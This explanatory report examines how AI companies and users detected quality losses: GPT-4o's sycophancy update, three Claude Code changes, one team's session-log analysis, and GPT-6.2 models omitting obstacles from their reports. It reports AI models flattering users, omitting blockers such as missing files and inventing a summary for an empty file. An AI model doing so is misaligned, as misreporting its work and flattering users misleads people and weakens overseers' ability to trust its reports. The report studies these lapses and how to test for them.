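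OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no measurements to support it. Retraining the model without the user-ratings reward would show how much that reward contributed.

The update had gone through four kinds of review. These included offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality, which generally looked good, and safety evaluations, which dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the model. But the company judged A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people rate highly, so high ratings were weak evidence that nothing else had suffered.

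In the fourth review, experienced staff used the model directly. Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked it. Given good scores and a vague warning, OpenAI launched the model, a decision it later described as wrong.

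OpenAI then committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effect to be small, so users had no warning of a change.

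### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, each meant to make the agent faster or briefer.

| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
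| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic had measured the effect of the first change beforehand. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Medium effort scored slightly lower in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks. The company announced the new default to users in an in-product message, so this was more an open trade-off than a silent removal. However, it misjudged what users wanted. Most kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the choice more visible, but enough complained that the company reversed the change.

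Anthropic keeps a session's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. The agent carried on working with less and less record of its reasons.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of the experiments suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took over a week.

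Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open idle sessions and estimated spending more time in them than in new ones. A state-coverage measure that recorded how long each session had been idle would have shown whether any test covered such sessions.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use initially reproduced the problems. Part of the remedy was to have more staff use exactly the version customers have.

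### Removing prompt lines one at a time

The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file) and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wrote it because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordier than its predecessor. The company found no regression in several weeks of testing and released the instruction with the model.

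When the complaints continued, Anthropic's engineers ablated the system prompt line by line, this time with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction in its next release.

A drop of this size is easy to miss. If the agent completes 70% of tasks without the line and 67% with it, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,800 attempts with each prompt, by the formula used earlier for comparing transcripts. A suite of a few hundred tasks would often fail to detect it, even if both prompts ran on the same tasks.

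Testing many lines on many evaluations also produces some false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't report how many lines, evaluations or attempts were behind its result. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing one line from the full prompt can detect this kind of harm because the other lines remain. It works less well when two lines give much the same instruction, since removing either leaves the other in force. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a user who reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the reversal. The user blamed them for making the agent skip rereading its source material, and got better results with a script that countered them. One user's experience is weak evidence, but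 removing the remaining brevity instructions as a group would be a simple way to test this explanation.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the line-by-line ablations. Changes that might make the agent less capable will also reach users gradually, after a longer trial period.

### Counting how often an agent reads before it edits

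Some users had meanwhile gathered their own evidence. Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo used data from Vanik's analysis in a complaint she filed on GitHub. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates the complaint to 2 April, three weeks before Anthropic published its findings.

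Vanik counted how many files the agent read for each edit, and how often it edited a file it had not recently read.

| Period in 2026 | Reads per edit | Edits to unread files | Share of all edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 72 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 3,476 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 5,028 | 33.7% |

Many edits would be correct even if the agent didn't read the file first, so skipping that step has little effect on the share of tasks completed. Suppose reading the file prevents a mistake in one edit out of 50. Over 1,000 edits, a rise in unread files from 6.2% to 33.7% would increase unchecked edits from 62 to 337 but add only five or six mistakes. If the agent normally makes about 100 mistakes per 1,000 edits, chance alone moves that total by about ten either way, which would hide the increase.

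A count like this needs no access to the model, because the logs were on the users' own computers and the agent produced new data whenever it worked. The count also records the steps the agent took to reach a result, which a test of the finished code does not.

Reads per edit is the harder of the two measures to interpret, because it falls when the agent reads less or edits more. Between the first and last periods in the table, reads dropped from 46.5% of tool calls to 31.0%, while edits rose from 7.1% to 15.4%, so the growth in editing accounts for more of the change in the ratio. An agent that split the same change into twice as many edits would halve the ratio without reading any less, so the ratio's fall does not establish the 70% reduction in research that Vanik describes. The share of edits to unread files more directly measures whether the agent reads a file before editing it.

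### Did Anthropic's changes cause the decline?

InfoQ notes that Anthropic's findings do not verify every claim in the analysis, but considers the symptoms a close match for the three causes. The dates match less well. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The reasoning bug began on 26 March, after the last period in the table, and the length limits began two weeks after Vanik's logs ended. Only the lower default could have contributed to the figures for 8 to 23 March, and most of the fall had happened before that period.

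Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, suggested another possible cause in his reply to the complaint on GitHub, which he repeated on Hacker News. Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it reasons, on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6. Cherny said this and the lower default effort could both have affected the depth of reasoning. The February date fits the start of the decline better than anything on Anthropic's later list.

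The baseline is also a problem, because it runs from 30 January to 12 February and so includes several days after the switch. It contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the March period, because most of the team's January logs had been lost. The ratio was 21.8 in the incomplete first week and 6.3 a week later, so it can vary a great deal even when nobody suspects a decline.

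The team was also changing how it worked. In February it ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and in early March it moved to five to ten or more, across ten projects. Vanik counts 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, though the user typed almost the same number of messages in both months. New projects may need a different mix of reading and editing. About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, helpers that the main agent launches to handle part of a job. If a subagent read a file and the main agent then edited it, the count might have classed the file as unread.

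This expansion came too late to explain the mid-February drop, but it may have affected the March figures. Its size is also uncertain. The percentages in the analysis imply about 16,000 tool calls in the two baseline weeks, more than ten for every request recorded in all of February. The February count is probably missing some requests, which would mean the real rise was less than 80-fold.

Claude wrote the report from logs of its own sessions and argues throughout for a single cause, that the model was reasoning less. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, a script that stopped the agent from giving up early was triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik's team wrote the script in response to such incidents, so it may have recorded none earlier only because it did not yet exist.

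The report also links the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users, which took effect between 5 and 12 March. Cherny replied that this changed only the display and did not reduce the reasoning. Vanik's own estimates support this, since they show that the reasoning became much shorter before Anthropic hid it. While the reasoning was still visible, its length correlated at 0.971 with the length of a signature attached to each block, so signature length could be used to estimate reasoning length later. The estimated median was 2,200 characters in the first days of the logs, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March, and 600 once all the reasoning was hidden.

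These logs are good evidence that one team's agents became less likely to read a file before editing it. They are much weaker evidence for any particular cause. They are not evidence about users in general, because the team did systems programming in unusually long sessions with more than 5,000 words of project rules.

Cherny listed settings that restored high effort and turned off adaptive thinking, so an experiment could have narrowed down the cause. Someone could have reset the code for 50 old tasks to its original state, run the tasks with each setting on and off, and counted edits to files the model had not read. Logs from after 7 April would also help, since Anthropic had restored the higher default by then. If the model was again reading files before editing them within days, the lower effort had probably suppressed that habit.

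The logs could not show why Anthropic made its changes either. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that many users suspected the company of weakening the product to save computing power, which Anthropic denied.

### Missing obstacles in GPT-6.2's reports

In November 2026 OpenAI found a loss by comparing its new models with the previous one, GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests, the new and old models scored about the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also relays this result from OpenAI's safety report.

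This omission resembles the earlier case in which a model invented a summary for an empty file. A user who receives a report that looks finished has no reason to look for a problem it omits, so complaints would reveal the loss slowly. OpenAI could find it quickly because someone had already thought to test for it. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, already had a section called "Blocker Deception".

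OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. The habit now depends on a few lines of a prompt. A developer using the models in another product may need to write similar lines, and an engineer who later shortens the Codex prompt could accidentally remove the protection. Running the same two tests after every change to the prompt would guard against that.

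### What it took to find each loss

| Loss | Baseline | Record of the behaviour | Who noticed | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's readiness to disagree | The previous GPT-4o | Testers' impressions, then early usage and feedback | Some expert testers, then users | OpenAI, which first overrode the testers |
| Coding quality under the length limits | The same prompt without the line | A broader set of evaluations | Users, then Anthropic's engineers | Anthropic |
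| Claude Code's reading before edits | Two weeks of early logs | Session logs on users' computers | Engineers who used it every day | Users for their own settings, Anthropic for the default |
| GPT-6.2's mention of obstacles | GPT-6 Astra | Two tests that covered omissions | OpenAI's evaluators | OpenAI |

How much anyone could conclude depended mostly on the quality of the baseline. Anthropic could run the same model with and without a single line, which ties the drop to that line. OpenAI could compare complete models on the same tests, which reveals a loss but not which part of the training caused it. Vanik had only logs of different work done at different times, so changes in the work were always another possible explanation.

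People who knew the old behaviour were most useful where no test existed. Before launch, OpenAI's testers noticed something that did not show up in any score, and Claude Code's heaviest users complained while Anthropic's evaluations still looked normal. Such people can also be wrong. Users often complain after an update, and Anthropic could not at first tell reports of real problems from the usual complaints.

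A company can turn a vague warning into a small test before deciding whether to launch. The GPT-4o testers could have written 100 messages in which the user was mistaken or planning something foolish, run them through both versions, and had colleagues judge, without knowing which version wrote each answer, whether it disagreed with the user. If 80 of the old version's answers had disagreed and 60 of the new one's, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 500 such tests. The test would have taken a day or two and given the testers a number to weigh against the A/B results.

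Someone also needs the power to delay the launch while this happens. OpenAI's testers could raise a concern in April 2025, but the company went ahead with the release because the metrics were favourable. Under its new rules, a qualitative concern can be enough to block a release.

Customers can't control a release, but they can prepare for one. A team that relies on an agent can back up its session logs, record the version and settings it used, and keep a few dozen finished tasks to rerun after each update. Vanik's team had detailed logs from the months when the agent seemed to get worse, but had lost most of those from January, when it worked as they expected.
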